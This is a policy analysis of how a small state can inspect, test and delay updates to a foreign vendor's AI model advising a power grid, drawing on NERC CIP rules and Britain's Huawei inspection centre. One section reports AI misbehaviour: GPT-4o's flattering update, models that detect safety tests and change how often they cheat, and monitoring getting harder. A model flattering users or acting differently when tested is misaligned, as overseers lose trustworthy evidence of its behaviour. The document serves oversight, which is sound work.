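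Another weakness is that utilities may soon be able to grant themselves some exceptions. Under the current standards, a utility whose equipment can't meet certain requirements has to apply for an exception. The successor standards let the utility decide for itself that a system can't comply, for example because it is a sealed device with few settings, and choose an equally effective alternative. FERC approved the change but worried that it would remove meaningful oversight, so it ordered NERC to set criteria, require utilities to report each use, and publish yearly totals for FERC. The same safeguards would suit AI, since an operator could describe almost any vendor's model as a sealed device.

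### Finding and cutting a vendor's connection

Vendors often maintain plant equipment remotely. CIP-005-7 requires operators of the more important systems to be able to see which vendor sessions are active, including automated sessions between machines, and to disable them. Controls on vendors' remote access have applied to smaller sites only since 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up*. A rule that FERC issued in September 2025 gives NERC 18 months from the rule's effective date to strengthen the standards on supply-chain risk.

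These requirements fit well when the model runs on the operator's own machines. If the vendor logs in to replace the weights, the operator can see the session and end it. The operator can also keep the connection closed except during an agreed window.

A plant's update procedures do little for a hosted AI model, because the vendor replaces the weights on its own computers and never opens a session into the operator's network. The operator can cut the connection to avoid an unwanted change, but that also ends the service. CISA advises operators to push data out to an AI system instead of giving it standing access to the plant. This protects the controllers from an intruder who comes in through the vendor, but the AI's answers may still be wrong.

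### What the guidance on AI adds

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners goes further on vendors than the CIP standards do. Operators should ask whether the product can run on their premises, or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Contracts should say when particular AI features can be switched on or off, and give the operator that control. Vendors should list the product's software components and say where the model runs. They should also warn customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action, even if no conventional security flaw is involved, which would close much of the gap in the patching rule.

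The guidance also tells operators to define in advance how poor the AI's results must become before the plant returns to non-AI systems. For the grid operator, the threshold might be three rejected switching recommendations in an hour. Without a set threshold, whoever is on shift has to decide when to stop using the AI.

The document is voluntary. It recommends that operators update and validate models regularly, but it has no equivalent of the 35-day cycle and doesn't settle what happens when the vendor wants to update and the operator wants to wait. In August 2026, Thapa and colleagues still found that existing frameworks offer critical-infrastructure operators limited guidance on handling vendor-controlled models.

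### Which lessons apply to a model

The most useful part of CIP-007 to copy is the rule that an operator must either install a patch or write down what it will do instead, by when, and who approved any extension. This rule works for new model weights as well as for a Windows patch, and it gives the buyer state's regulator a record to inspect. The 35-day periods are harder to defend because they are far too long for a flaw under active attack, and they can become even longer if an operator lets its vendor decide when they start.

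Antivirus programs depend on frequently updated lists of new threats, and CIP-007 requires a process for testing and installing those lists. NERC suggests that a workstation exposed to portable drives may take each list almost at once, while a machine on which a false alarm could interrupt operations should get it only after thorough testing. An AI system's filters resemble these lists, so an update to a filter that only screens maintenance reports could be installed quickly, but an update to one that can block switching recommendations needs a trial first.

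The applicability check mostly fails for model weights. An engineer can dismiss a patch for a component the plant doesn't use, but can't accept only part of a new set of weights. Configuration records are also less informative, because operators can record a version number for the weights, as CIP-010 requires for installed software, but can't tell from it how the model will behave.

The CIP standards also might not cover the model, because they apply to equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An operator might argue that a model that only gives advice falls outside this definition. That argument is weak when staff have so little time to review each recommendation. Still, a buyer state would do better to name such models in its own rules than to wait for an auditor to decide.

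If the rules do apply, the operator must still comply with them when the model is hosted elsewhere. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the new standards, stresses that utilities remain responsible for proving compliance when a third party does the work. Auditors may want a vendor's documents overnight, and a utility that can't produce them will often be found non-compliant. A foreign AI company with thousands of customers has little reason to respond that quickly unless its contract requires it.

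An operator cannot set a maintenance window for a hosted model, because the vendor decides when to update it. The update might reach every customer at once, and it might come during a severe storm. The nearest substitute is for the vendor to run the old and new versions side by side for an agreed period, so that the operator can choose which night to switch. The vendor needs extra computing capacity to do this, and the operator must trust the vendor not to change the old version.

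An operator with a local model may have more maintenance windows than a plant engineer is used to. Nobody can take a turbine's controller out of service while the turbine is running, but a control room that has kept up its manual skills can work without an advisory model for an hour on a quiet night. This gets harder as staff come to depend on the model. An operator that regularly practises working without the model can keep taking it offline for updates, and also learns how long it could manage if it lost the model.

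## What telecom equipment taught about inspecting a foreign supplier

An operator can use a valid signature to confirm who sent an update, but not whether its code is sound. For more than a decade, Britain tried to determine whether the code from one foreign supplier, the Chinese telecom equipment maker Huawei, was sound. Huawei won a role in a major upgrade of BT's network in 2004 and later supplied most of the large British operators. In 2010 it agreed with the government that specialists in Britain would examine its products, including their source code, the text that programmers write and can read.

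### A laboratory the supplier paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, employed its staff and covered its costs. But its main duty was to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, later took over the work. The staff had to be British nationals with the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ, and a panel led by GCHQ chose his successor.

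After a parliamentary committee called for closer supervision, the government set up an Oversight Board in 2014. Its members included officials, network operators and Huawei executives, and GCHQ, as chair, had the final say when they disagreed. Each year Ernst & Young checked, at the government's expense, whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The first audit found that Huawei's British management was setting the inspectors' bonuses, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only afterwards. The Board rated this a low risk, but a buyer state that copies the arrangement should give the vendor no say in inspectors' pay.

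The centre sent its findings to the British authorities, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was of national importance, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while the operators protected themselves. It withheld details in this way in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

The centre stayed small because its staff needed security clearance, and some recruits resigned when they saw the clearance questionnaire. It had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2019. In 2019 the team completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of larger network designs. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

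For years, Huawei's headquarters sent the inspectors only the source code for features that British operators had bought. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) records that the company had sent everything again by December 2017, and that the centre found more code in every new package than in the old one. Before then, the Board had judged the risks to national security "sufficiently mitigated" in 2015, in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). An inspectorate therefore needs to check that it has received the complete code, and the best way is to try to build the product from it.

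### Matching the source code to the installed software

A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment. A dishonest supplier could show inspectors harmless source code and ship a binary built from a version with one extra line, perhaps to open a hidden login. A supplier could also ship the wrong version by mistake. In either case, the inspectors would have examined code that operators were not using.

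Binary equivalence is proof that the inspected source code produces the installed software. The inspectors build the software themselves and compare their binary with the one supplied to operators. The two files may differ, because some compilers insert the date or a folder name, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. A reproducible build meets a stricter standard, because the same source code and tools must produce exactly the same file every time. Anyone with the code and tools can then build the file and compare its short fingerprint with that of the supplier's binary.

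The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because it had only part of the code. When it tried again with Huawei's engineers, they found that Huawei couldn't reliably repeat its own builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the problems. The build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers could produce different output from the same input, or output that depended on a machine setting. Components with the same version number differed significantly in content. The centre could not recreate many of these conditions in Banbury.

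By early 2018 the engineers could rebuild one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. In 2019 the centre verified eight builds, but the NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was producing the matching builds through a special project for Britain and not as part of its normal work.

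| Board's report | Binary equivalence | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Not yet shown | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | One product rebuilt | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | Four pilot products supplied, checks unfinished | Only limited assurance, no material progress on earlier faults |
| 2020 | Eight builds verified | Only limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | Eight builds met the standard | Many individual faults fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

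Huawei promised binary equivalence from December 2020 for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept the promise, because the government has published no annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

### Why the Board could give only limited assurance

The Board was cautious partly because the source code had not been shown to produce the binary. But it also pointed out that binary equivalence does not show whether the code is secure or well made, and the code was poor.

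The 2019 report gives the example of 4G base station software that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. An engineer who patched one copy would have left the others vulnerable. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. The inspectors also found instructions that replaced a safe memory function with an unsafe one but kept the safe function's name, so a reviewer who searched for the unsafe name would have missed them.

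Security fixes could introduce new weaknesses. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. Huawei patched them within the agreed time, but the patch added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. This is reassuring about Huawei's intentions but less so about the inspection, because a deliberate weakness in such untidy code would look much like another mistake.

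The centre also had little power to act on what it found. It reported to the operators, and the Board expected them to take the findings into account. One operator deployed a text-message system despite problems in the evaluation, on the expectation that it would move to a newer version that the centre could examine. The 2018 report noted that the operator had not yet moved. The NCSC could direct Huawei's repairs as a last resort, and did so once in 2019, but warned that this was not a sustainable way to run a network.

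The Board nevertheless saw the discoveries as a sign that the system was working. British operators learned of several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, which operators elsewhere without such a centre would have had to find themselves. The inspectors understood the equipment well enough to help operators manage it. But they couldn't improve the supplier's engineering, and they could give only limited assurance while its processes were poor.

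### Why Britain changed course in July 2020

The arrangement broke down because of the United States, which had no part in it. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies named. The list soon covered Huawei's British subsidiary too, and therefore the centre, which then had trouble getting some of its testing tools. The listing probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for another company's ageing operating system, which ran on many circuit boards in British networks.

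Huawei began to replace American components. The centre started examining the modified products late in 2019 and warned that it would need more hardware expertise, and that this might limit how many products it could cover. The NCSC still thought the changes were manageable. In January 2020 the government decided to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limit them to 35% of the rest.

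On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to certain products made abroad with American technology (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items*, 2020). Huawei could no longer rely on chips from its usual manufacturers. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to reorganise its supply chain, and did not have enough confidence in any of the alternatives. Ten years of inspection had taught the British a great deal about Huawei's old products, but much less about future ones with different components.

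The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced on 14 July that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. For fibre broadband, where a sudden ban might have left operators dependent on a single supplier, the government only advised them to stop buying new Huawei equipment within two years.

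The NCSC also gave a more immediate reason. The sanctions might stop Huawei from sending products and designs to the centre, which would prevent the British safeguards from working at all, according to a statement quoted in 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report*. Huawei addressed that problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a new company that was not on the American list, as the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes. No legal restructuring could undo the change of components, so that change better explains a ban that was meant to be permanent. Washington had also been pressing London to exclude Huawei, which probably influenced the decision.

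A buyer of AI therefore has to consider other governments besides the vendor's. A model from one country may run on chips from a second, made with tools from a third, and an export order by any of them could change the system the buyer's inspectors have learned to understand. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of such changes and pay for a new inspection, but it can't guarantee that the inspection will succeed.

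The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave the new policy a legal basis. Network operators must identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, prepare for them, and limit the damage if one occurs. Ministers can add more specific duties, and the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for a serious breach. The Act also lets a minister designate a supplier and direct operators to restrict or remove its equipment. In October 2022 the government used this power to make the 2027 deadline binding.

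The Act closed the gap that the text-message system had exposed by making official instructions about designated suppliers binding on operators. Its duties fall mainly on companies that the buyer state can regulate, so operators must obtain what they need from foreign suppliers by contract. A similar law for AI could require the grid operator to show that it can inspect, delay and reverse updates, which would strengthen its position in negotiations with the vendor.

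### Security updates for banned equipment

A ban on a supplier usually leaves its existing equipment in service for years, and often only that supplier can provide the fixes the equipment still needs. Britain's long deadline helped because it left Huawei with several years of British business, and so a reason to cooperate, while the inspectors stayed to check its work. During 2020, the year of the ban, Huawei and the operators replaced or updated 35% of the boards with the ageing operating system, and Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported.

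The United States faced the same difficulty when it restricted exports to Huawei in 2019. Some rural American operators used Huawei equipment, and a complete ban on dealings would have disrupted its maintenance. The Commerce Department therefore issued a temporary general licence for transactions needed to maintain and support existing networks, according to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a law firm's alert. The department repeatedly extended the licence at short notice, the last time until 13 August 2020, and then let it lapse. Operators could patch their networks while the licence lasted, but they could not plan more than a few months ahead.

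In June 2024 the department banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from making new American sales from 20 July and from providing updates from 29 September. People could lawfully keep using the program, but without new threat lists. Shortly before the update ban took effect, Kaspersky used its update channel to replace its program on many American computers with another company's product, and some owners complained that they had not expected it. The roughly 100 days between the announcement and the update ban may be enough to change the antivirus program on a laptop, but that is far too little time to replace an AI model that staff rely on to run a power grid.

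The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) provides the clearest example of a ban that blocks security fixes. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a threat to national security and will not approve for sale. In October 2025 it barred manufacturers from modifying listed equipment that it had approved earlier (FCC, 2026), and software updates can count as modifications. When it added foreign-made drones to the list that December, manufacturers could no longer fix drones that Americans already owned.

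The FCC then began to make exceptions. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reports that the agency waived the rule for drones in January 2026, and for foreign-made routers in March, as soon as it had listed them. The FCC (2026) said the router waiver covered updates that patch vulnerabilities or keep the devices working. Both waivers were due to expire early in 2027, but in May the agency extended them until at least 1 January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the agency also widened them to cover some larger modifications.

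On 28 July 2026 the FCC listed foreign-made robots and power inverters. Inverters convert the output of solar panels and batteries into a form the grid can use. The listing required another waiver because it would otherwise have barred even updates that protect consumers, as the FCC (2026) acknowledged. There is little evidence of attacks on devices the rule left unpatched, because the waivers came quickly, but the regulator recognised that its ban would create insecure equipment.

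These exceptions also leave the supplier that the government distrusts in control of the updates. Manufacturers generally don't have to tell the FCC about minor modifications, which include many software updates, so the agency may never see what they install. The British approach was slower and more expensive, but it kept inspectors in place while operators removed the equipment. A buyer state that plans to ban an AI vendor should specify in the ban how long fixes may continue, who will inspect them, and what operators should do if the vendor refuses to supply them.

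### What carries over to AI

Much of this experience applies directly to the ordinary software around a model, such as its serving software and tool permissions. Inspectors can read the code, require reproducible builds and check that the operator has installed what they examined.

A model's weights have no human-readable source code. The vendor's training data and training code are the nearest equivalent, but even an inspector who read all of them could not reliably predict what the model would recommend in a storm.

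The inspector also could not normally reproduce the weights by retraining the model. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Training divides such sums among many chips, which may combine their results in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences can grow.

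Engineers can make the chips do their calculations in a fixed order, though this usually slows them down. The inspector would then need the vendor's exact software, the same type of hardware and enough money to repeat the training, which rules out most buyers of large models. Even a perfect match would prove only that this data and code had produced these weights. It wouldn't show whether the model was safe, just as binary equivalence didn't show whether Huawei's code was any good.

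A local deployment makes it easier to confirm that the operator installs the same model the inspectors tested. The inspectors can test the file of weights that the operator will install and record its fingerprint, which the operator can check against its own copy before installation. They don't need to match source code to the software built from it, because they test the working file directly. If the operator later compresses the weights to fit its hardware, the compressed version needs its own tests. With a hosted model, the operator never holds the file, and the vendor could give inspectors one version and run another.

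Inspectors therefore have to concentrate on testing a model's behaviour before it goes live and on examining the process that produced it. In June 2018, for example, the NCSC examined Huawei's development process at a meeting in Shanghai. The company presented its official procedure for managing software components, with some evidence that staff followed it. The NCSC then chose one component, OpenSSL, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws, so the official procedure was a poor guide to how the company developed software.

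Inspectors at an AI company could work in the same way. They might pick one change in the grid model's behaviour and ask for the training examples behind it, the name of the person who approved them, every test the vendor ran and the results it decided not to publish. They could also pick a short stretch of the training at random, rerun it from one saved copy of the weights, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. Accepting a close match leaves some room for tampering, but a vendor fails a basic test if it can't produce the saved copies or explain its own records.

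Speed is a more serious obstacle. In 2019 the British centre had about 39 staff and did 46 evaluations, which is roughly ten months of one person's time per evaluation, including time spent on tools and other reports. If the grid operator's vendor released a new model every month, inspecting that one product at the same rate would take about ten full-time specialists. A buyer state could instead inspect the vendor's process once a year, test each set of weights more briefly, and reserve full evaluations for major releases. This would be a weaker check on any single update, so the operator would still need to limit what the model can do.

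Custom versions make inspection harder. The NCSC wanted all British operators to use the same version of each Huawei product, preferably one widely used abroad, so that a single evaluation could cover them all. In 2019 it found five versions of the 5G base station across four operators. If an AI vendor trains a separate model for each utility, the advice may improve, but inspectors will have to test every model. Shared testing would be easier if utilities could use the same weights and put local details in the system instructions, although each utility would still need to test its own instructions.

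Smaller countries could also share inspectors. The Banbury centre did a few evaluations for networks outside Britain, with agreement from Huawei and GCHQ. A joint centre would need staff whom several governments trust and rules about who learns of a flaw first. It would also need access to the AI system, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. Huawei opened its code to inspectors because it wanted to sell to British operators, and it approved the building where they kept the code. An AI company may consider its weights too valuable to leave in a foreign laboratory, and a single grid operator is probably too small a customer to change its mind.

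## Testing a new model version before it goes live

Testing a new model version is only worth doing if the operator may refuse it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this power "version sovereignty", meaning control over replacing a model, returning to an earlier one, staying on one version and choosing when to upgrade. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments. It concerns armed forces, but a grid operator needs the same powers. Wei and Shu note that US government purchasing guidance already stresses evaluating new model versions before deployment.

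### From quarantine to full service

Suppose the vendor delivers version 8 of the grid operator's model while version 7 is in service. The operator loads version 8 onto quarantined machines, which have no connection to the control room, the vendor or the internet. If the package contains malicious code, it can damage only those machines, which the operator can wipe.

The operator confirms that it has the right version by comparing the model file's fingerprint with the vendor's. It also records the system instructions, filters and serving software that will run with the model. A model that passes with one set of instructions may fail with another, so the operator has to test and approve the whole combination.

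Version 8 then goes through a fixed set of local tests. The cases come from the operator's history, including storms, near misses, past bad recommendations and the fault that the update should correct. A grid simulator can calculate whether a recommended action would overload a line, and engineers judge what the simulator can't calculate. The vendor should not see the cases, because it could train a model to pass them without making the model safer.

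The operator runs the same tests on version 7, the old model, for comparison. The overall score can rise while one kind of advice gets worse, so the operator should decide beforehand which kinds must not get worse at all. Advice on re-energising lines near repair crews is an obvious candidate. Running the tests twice on version 7 also shows how often its answers differ through randomness alone.

In the parallel run, version 8 receives live data and makes recommendations that the control room never sees, while staff keep using version 7. This exposes the new version to conditions that nobody thought to put in the test set. The parallel run can't show what state the grid would be in after an hour of following version 8's advice, because staff don't act on that advice.

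Finally, the operator lets version 8 make a small share of the real recommendations, perhaps 1%, in a region with spare capacity. If the results are good, it raises the share to 10% and then 100%, keeping version 7 loaded in case it has to go back. Starting with a small share limits the damage from gross errors but reveals little about rare ones. At 1%, staff receive 100 recommendations a day from version 8. A fault that spoils 3% of them has a 95% chance of appearing on the first day, but a fault that spoils 0.1% would take 30 days to reach the same chance.

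An illustrative timetable might look like this:

| Step | Routine update | Update against an active attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and identity | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Fixed tests and comparison | 2 days | 1 hour, graded by simulator only |
| Parallel run | 3 days | 1 hour |
| 1% of recommendations | 2 days | Omitted |
| 10% of recommendations | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Total before full release | About 10 days | About 4 hours |

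During the 10% stage, the flawed version still makes 90% of the recommendations. Any restrictions the operator imposed on version 7 should stay in force until the changeover is complete.

A customer of a hosted model can't isolate a new version for testing, and depends on the vendor to run the old and new versions side by side. Asking each version the same few hundred questions every day would reveal a large unannounced change, though probably not a subtle one.

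### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose each recommendation has the same chance p of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that n tests in a row turn up no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a new model version passes every test, the statistical "rule of three" gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which is three divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, which at 10,000 recommendations a day still allows up to about ten bad ones daily. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean tests.

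| Most bad recommendations the operator will accept | Failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a day | 0.1% | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| One a day | 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 days |
| One a month | 1 in 300,000 | 900,000 | 3 months |
| One a year | 1 in 3.65 million | 11 million | 3 years |

An operator testing a new version at the rate of normal use must watch it for about three times the interval that it wants to guarantee, so showing that the version fails less than once a year takes about three years. No vendor will keep a version unchanged for that long. Testing the model therefore cannot provide enough evidence about errors that must almost never happen, and for these the operator has to rely on permissions, protective relays and people.

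One failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so an operator that finds one bad answer needs roughly 4,700 tests to support the same 0.1% limit. Insisting on a perfect score is also wasteful, because a version with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the target, would fail at least one of 3,000 tests about a quarter of the time.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety when the vendor can make repeated attempts. A version that fails on one in a thousand recommendations has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the vendor submits twelve such versions in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. The operator should therefore count rejected versions as well as accepted ones, and include some new test cases each time.

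The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real use, and grid tests easily break both assumptions. If engineers produce 3,000 cases by changing the names and numbers in 100 situations, the evidence may be worth little more than 100 tests, which can only support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. If just 30 of the 3,000 cases involve severe storms, a clean result is compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% during storms. An operator that cares most about storms has to test them far more often than they occur. Live data has a similar weakness, because 30,000 recommendations from three mild days in May provide hardly any information about how the model will perform in January.

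Engineers also have to judge whether each answer was good. At ten minutes a case, the figure used earlier for working out a recommendation by hand, 30,000 cases would take them 5,000 hours. They can save time by concentrating on the cases where versions 7 and 8 disagree. Where the two agree, any error is one that version 7 also makes, and the operator already has months of experience with those. If the versions differ in 2% of 30,000 parallel recommendations, the engineers would have 600 cases to review, which would take 100 hours. If none of version 8's answers in those cases is bad, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failures it adds is 0.01%, or one a day.

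This works only if the operator can tell automatically when two answers differ, which is hard with free text. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output to a common format before anything else uses it. For the grid operator, that could be a short record naming the line, the action and the time.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a faulty update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after a review that resembled much of this procedure. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run automated tests of ability and behaviour, asked its own experts to try the model, checked its safety and given it to a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed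 to like the model. Some experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the positive results.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

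The trial with a few users failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. A control room could make the same mistake by judging a new version on how often staff accept its advice. A model that sounds more confident would score better even if its advice were worse. The operator should instead have engineers check a sample of the recommendations without knowing which version made them, and compare the forecasts with what happened on the grid.

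OpenAI had also tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited the model's flattery. A buyer should therefore test the finished version even if the vendor can show good results for every part of the update.

The experts' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, and the company has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good. A grid operator could give its senior shift engineers a similar right to hold a version for a few days without proving a fault. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A customer using the hosted model would not have known there was an update to test.

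### Models that recognise a test

Test results may also mislead because a model can often detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Both Chinese and American models have shown it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found it in several leading Chinese models and gave one of them, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the developer's own report on its Mythos 5.2 model. Based on the model's internal activity, a judge model classified 43% of the test transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for the company's Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema objects, a buyer can't learn from these percentages whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how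 much.

Experiments on that point disagree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single artificial task.

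*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It studied long tasks in which a model comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

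A grid operator can't simply correct for this by assuming that real performance will be somewhat worse than the test score. Version 8 might respect a "do not energise" tag because it suspects a safety test, or ignore the tag because it thinks the test is about speed. It is better to make the tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The operator can replay real records in their usual format, with the usual gaps and typing errors, and avoid sequences in which a major line fails every ten minutes. It can also slip some of the fixed cases into the parallel run. If version 8 handles them differently there, the fixed tests are a poor guide to its behaviour in service. (A simple forecasting model that only processes numbers is unlikely to have this problem.)

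Even in the parallel run, the model may be able to detect that it is being tested. If version 8 recommends opening a line and the live data repeatedly show the line still closed, the model has evidence that nobody is following its advice. The stage in which the new version makes a small share of the real recommendations doesn't have this flaw, so that stage is worth keeping in all but the most urgent updates.

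Supervision after release has limits too. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. An operator should therefore give more weight to the model's recommendations and their effects on the grid than to its explanations. None of these methods reliably exposes behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden and that appears only in rare circumstances.

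### Domestic companies that screen a foreign vendor's updates

France and Germany have companies that run American cloud services on separate domestic machines. S3NS, which Thales controls, offers Google's cloud in France. Bleu, owned equally by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud to French public bodies and operators of critical systems. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers it to the German public sector. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* describes the environments of Bleu and Delos as independently owned and operated.

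S3NS has given the most detailed account of how it handles updates, in Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. When Google releases an update, S3NS diverts it to a quarantine environment that holds no customer data. Automated tools open each binary, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with that of the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install the update. The company can also read Google's source code, but because it examines the files it will install, it depends less on proving that the source code matches them, which was so hard to do for Huawei. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, approved the service in December 2025 under its SecNumCloud scheme, which requires annual audits and a full review every three years.

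S3NS has nearly 200 staff, and about five million components of its system are updated each year. If staff spent one minute checking each update, the work would take about 83,000 hours, the full working time of about 50 people. Software must therefore do almost all of the checks, and people can look closely at only a small selection.

Less detail is public about the German service. According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, a third-party profile, the authorities audit and control the service's updates, and the German cybersecurity agency monitors data leaving the cloud. Orange Business' *Cloud de confiance* emphasises that French teams run Bleu around the clock from data centres separate from Microsoft's. That gives Bleu physical control of the machines, but a customer should still ask who may delay an update and for how long.

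Thales does not mention a limit on how long S3NS may hold an update or a penalty for refusing one. The profile of Delos suggests that holding one is technically possible, since it describes a cloud that keeps working without updates in a crisis, but known flaws accumulate in the meantime. Refusing an update permanently is harder, because later updates usually depend on earlier ones. With 200 people, S3NS could hardly maintain its own version of Google's cloud, so a refusal probably means waiting for Google to send a better update. A buyer state negotiating a similar arrangement should ask how many updates the company has refused, how long its longest delay was and whether the vendor kept supporting it during that delay.

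Comparing the behaviour of the old and new versions would work for AI models too. S3NS plans to add managed AI services. If a vendor let a company like S3NS hold its model's weights, the model would run on domestic machines and the vendor could no longer replace it unnoticed. The cloud company could handle quarantine and identity, but it would need the grid operator's engineers to judge switching advice.

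### Whether a small state could staff the testing

The work is manageable for one system. Suppose the grid operator receives a new version every month, and the simulator grades all but 300 of the 3,000 fixed cases. Engineers would spend about 50 hours on those 300, 100 hours on the disagreements in the parallel run and 33 hours checking every recommendation during two days at 1%, which is a little more than one full-time job. A team of six to eight might be enough to do this work, maintain the simulator and test cases, handle security and cover nights and holidays. These figures are illustrative. The team would be far smaller than the 39 people at the Huawei centre, mainly because it would not be reading code.

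Finding qualified testers is harder than paying for them. The control room also needs the engineers who can tell a good switching recommendation from a bad one that looks plausible, especially during a storm or an attack. Hospitals and telephone networks would each need their own experts. A country of one million people could probably test the model that advises its power grid, but not every AI product in every critical system.

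Governments have begun to share some of the general work of testing. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. In June, AISI released parts of its testing software for anyone to use. The UK and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI. None of these steps creates a joint team that accepts or rejects updates. Delos Cloud (2025) has come closer to sharing operational work, through an alliance with Bleu to cooperate on technical matters in major crises.

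A joint centre for several small states could confirm a version's identity, look for ordinary security flaws and test whether the model follows instructions hidden in documents. Each member would still have to test the model's advice about its own grid, because a model can work well on one country's grid but not on another's. The centre would also have to keep its test cases secret from the vendor, which gets harder with each added member.

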